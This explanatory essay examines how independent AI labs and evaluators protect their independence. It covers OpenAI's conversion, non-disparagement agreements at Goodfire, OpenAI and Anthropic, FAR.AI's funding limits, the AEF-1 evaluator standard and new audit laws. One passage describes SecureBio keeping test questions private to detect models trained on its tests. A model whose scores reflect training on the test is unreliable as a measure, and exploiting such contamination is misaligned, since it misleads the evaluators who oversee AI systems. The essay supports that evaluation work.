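Foundations fear that a nonprofit lab they fund will turn into a company, because they can't normally take a donation back. Someone who gave OpenAI $1 million in 2016 received no stake in today's company for it. Researchers who accepted lower pay for the mission lost something too, unless they later received shares.

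Charity law did create some obstacles to OpenAI's conversion. The Omidyar Network helped petition California's attorney general to examine it, and OpenAI worked with regulators in California and Delaware before filing its new certificate, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The regulators could demand answers on the public's behalf, though they didn't prevent the conversion. If Goodfire dropped its stated benefit, only its shareholders could demand such answers under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations.

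Biderman has a good answer to the foundations' question. A prominent venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, more than 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status, and she refused. Turning down that much money is much better evidence than a promise. Her refusal doesn't bind whoever runs EleutherAI next, however, and even if the lab stays a nonprofit, the people who made it valuable can leave for companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired some of its staff away for three or four times the pay.

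### What former employees may say

Staff usually see a change of direction before anyone else. Most companies reasonably make them sign non-disclosure agreements to protect confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even if it reveals nothing confidential. If the agreement is itself secret, the person who signed it can't explain their silence.

In the discussion of Goodfire's customers in *themanxloiner's shortform* on LessWrong, a critic said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. The critic thought this made it harder to trust Goodfire to respond to evidence that its training methods were dangerous. McGrath replied, "Fair," and accepted that this was a barrier to trust. He said Goodfire's default paperwork no longer included non-disparagement terms, but that it wouldn't be appropriate to go into details.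 He hoped Goodfire would earn trust through its future actions.

McGrath's answer implies that such terms were once standard at Goodfire. He didn't confirm that any agreements were secret or say whether people who had already signed were now free to speak. Even with the terms removed from its default paperwork, Goodfire could still use them in special cases, such as when someone leaves after a dispute. The company doesn't seem to have said more about it publicly.

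Suppose half of the researchers who leave a company that has abandoned its mission would normally criticise it. The chance that six such researchers would all stay silent is less than 2% (0.5⁶), so silence from six former employees would be good evidence that the company had not abandoned its mission. But if all six had signed non-disparagement agreements, they would probably be silent either way. Outsiders who don't know what the six signed can't tell how strong the evidence from their silence is.

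Goodfire's terms may have been far milder than OpenAI's once were. According to an account posted by Willison (2024), OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from criticizing the company for life and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose shares worth millions of dollars. Nobody in the discussion of Goodfire's terms has accused it of threatening anyone's shares.

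Anthropic has said more about its agreements with employees than Goodfire has. McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement terms to shares that employees had already earned. He also said that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement could now say so, even if a non-disclosure term had prevented it, and that Anthropic would not enforce past agreements against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. If Anthropic keeps to this, outsiders can infer more from a former employee's silence about safety than they otherwise could. Goodfire could make the same promises without revealing anything about a particular employee.

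### Rules for outside evaluators

Contracts with AI developers can restrict an organisation in much the same way. On its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its revenue and promises to disclose the share. It keeps the right to publish insights that reveal nothing confidential, and says it has refused contracts that would have removed this right. It may delay publication while a developer fixes a dangerous flaw, but not to protect the developer from competition.

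FAR.AI signs non-disclosure agreements, so it often can't comment on tests of unreleased models. It says it will never sign anything that endangers its freedom to comment on publicly available models. This seems a sensible compromise, since developers won't let outsiders examine unreleased models without some secrecy. But it means the public learns least about a model before its release, when a warning could still delay it.

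The 10% limit means FAR.AI could survive losing every developer as a client. It covers charities acting for developers but doesn't mention personal gifts from developers' employees, which are very important to Transluce. Goodfire could hardly adopt such a limit if it wants several AI developers as major customers.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators that Transluce established, has tried to set common rules. It released a standard, AEF-1, at the public launch advertised in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's conditions. An evaluator must at least be able to send the model any questions it likes, and ideally should see the model's internals. It also needs enough computing power and time, and control over its methods and how it presents the results.

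SecureBio, which tests whether AI could help someone make biological weapons, helped write the AEF-1 standard and describes how it applies it. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters and discloses which versions it got. It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, but never if payment depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds anything, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions.

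SecureBio also keeps some test questions entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. If a model scores 90% on questions the developer might have seen and 60% on the private ones, the developer may have trained it on the test. Interpretability tools need the same kind of held-out check if developers start using them in training.

AEF-1 can't make a developer grant access. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. They found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access had partial independence at most. They counted a grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasted, but free credits from a provider as only partly under its control. By that measure, donations give a lab more independence than free access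 to a developer's models, although a lab that tests closed models needs both.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation still relies on developers' goodwill. Developers control the terms because they either invite evaluators or pay them. The researchers want to separate who pays from who evaluates. They work for evaluation organisations and could benefit from such a system, but the problem they describe also arises in other industries when companies pay their own auditors.

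New laws may reduce this dependence a little. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn official recognition by showing their expertise and independence, but Kalkar and colleagues note that it doesn't require any developer to use them. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission asked experts what independence requirements outside evaluators should meet. The Commission's AI Office is also one of Transluce's clients, so Transluce may have to follow rules set by an organisation that pays it.

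### Safeguards an outsider can check

| Safeguard | What an outsider can check | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | The stated benefit, from the certificate | How directors weigh it against profit |
| Investors' rights | Those in the certificate | Those in private agreements |
| Charitable status | Yearly tax returns | Why the charity chose or dropped a project |
| FAR.AI's 10% limit | Total revenue, and the share it discloses | Whether it counts all the relevant income |
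| Staff agreements | What the company publishes and signers may reveal | Everything else |
| AEF-1 | Access, funding and redactions disclosed in reports | Informal pressure, and findings that never reach a report |

FAR.AI posts its tax returns for 2022 to 2024 on its website, along with its original application for charitable status. Public benefit corporations such as Goodfire file no similar public documents, so outsiders rely much more on what the company chooses to reveal. Goodfire could easily change this by publishing its certificate and its statements to shareholders, listing its directors, letting former employees say what they signed, and disclosing who pays for its work at OpenAI. It could do all of this without revealing a training method or a customer's data.
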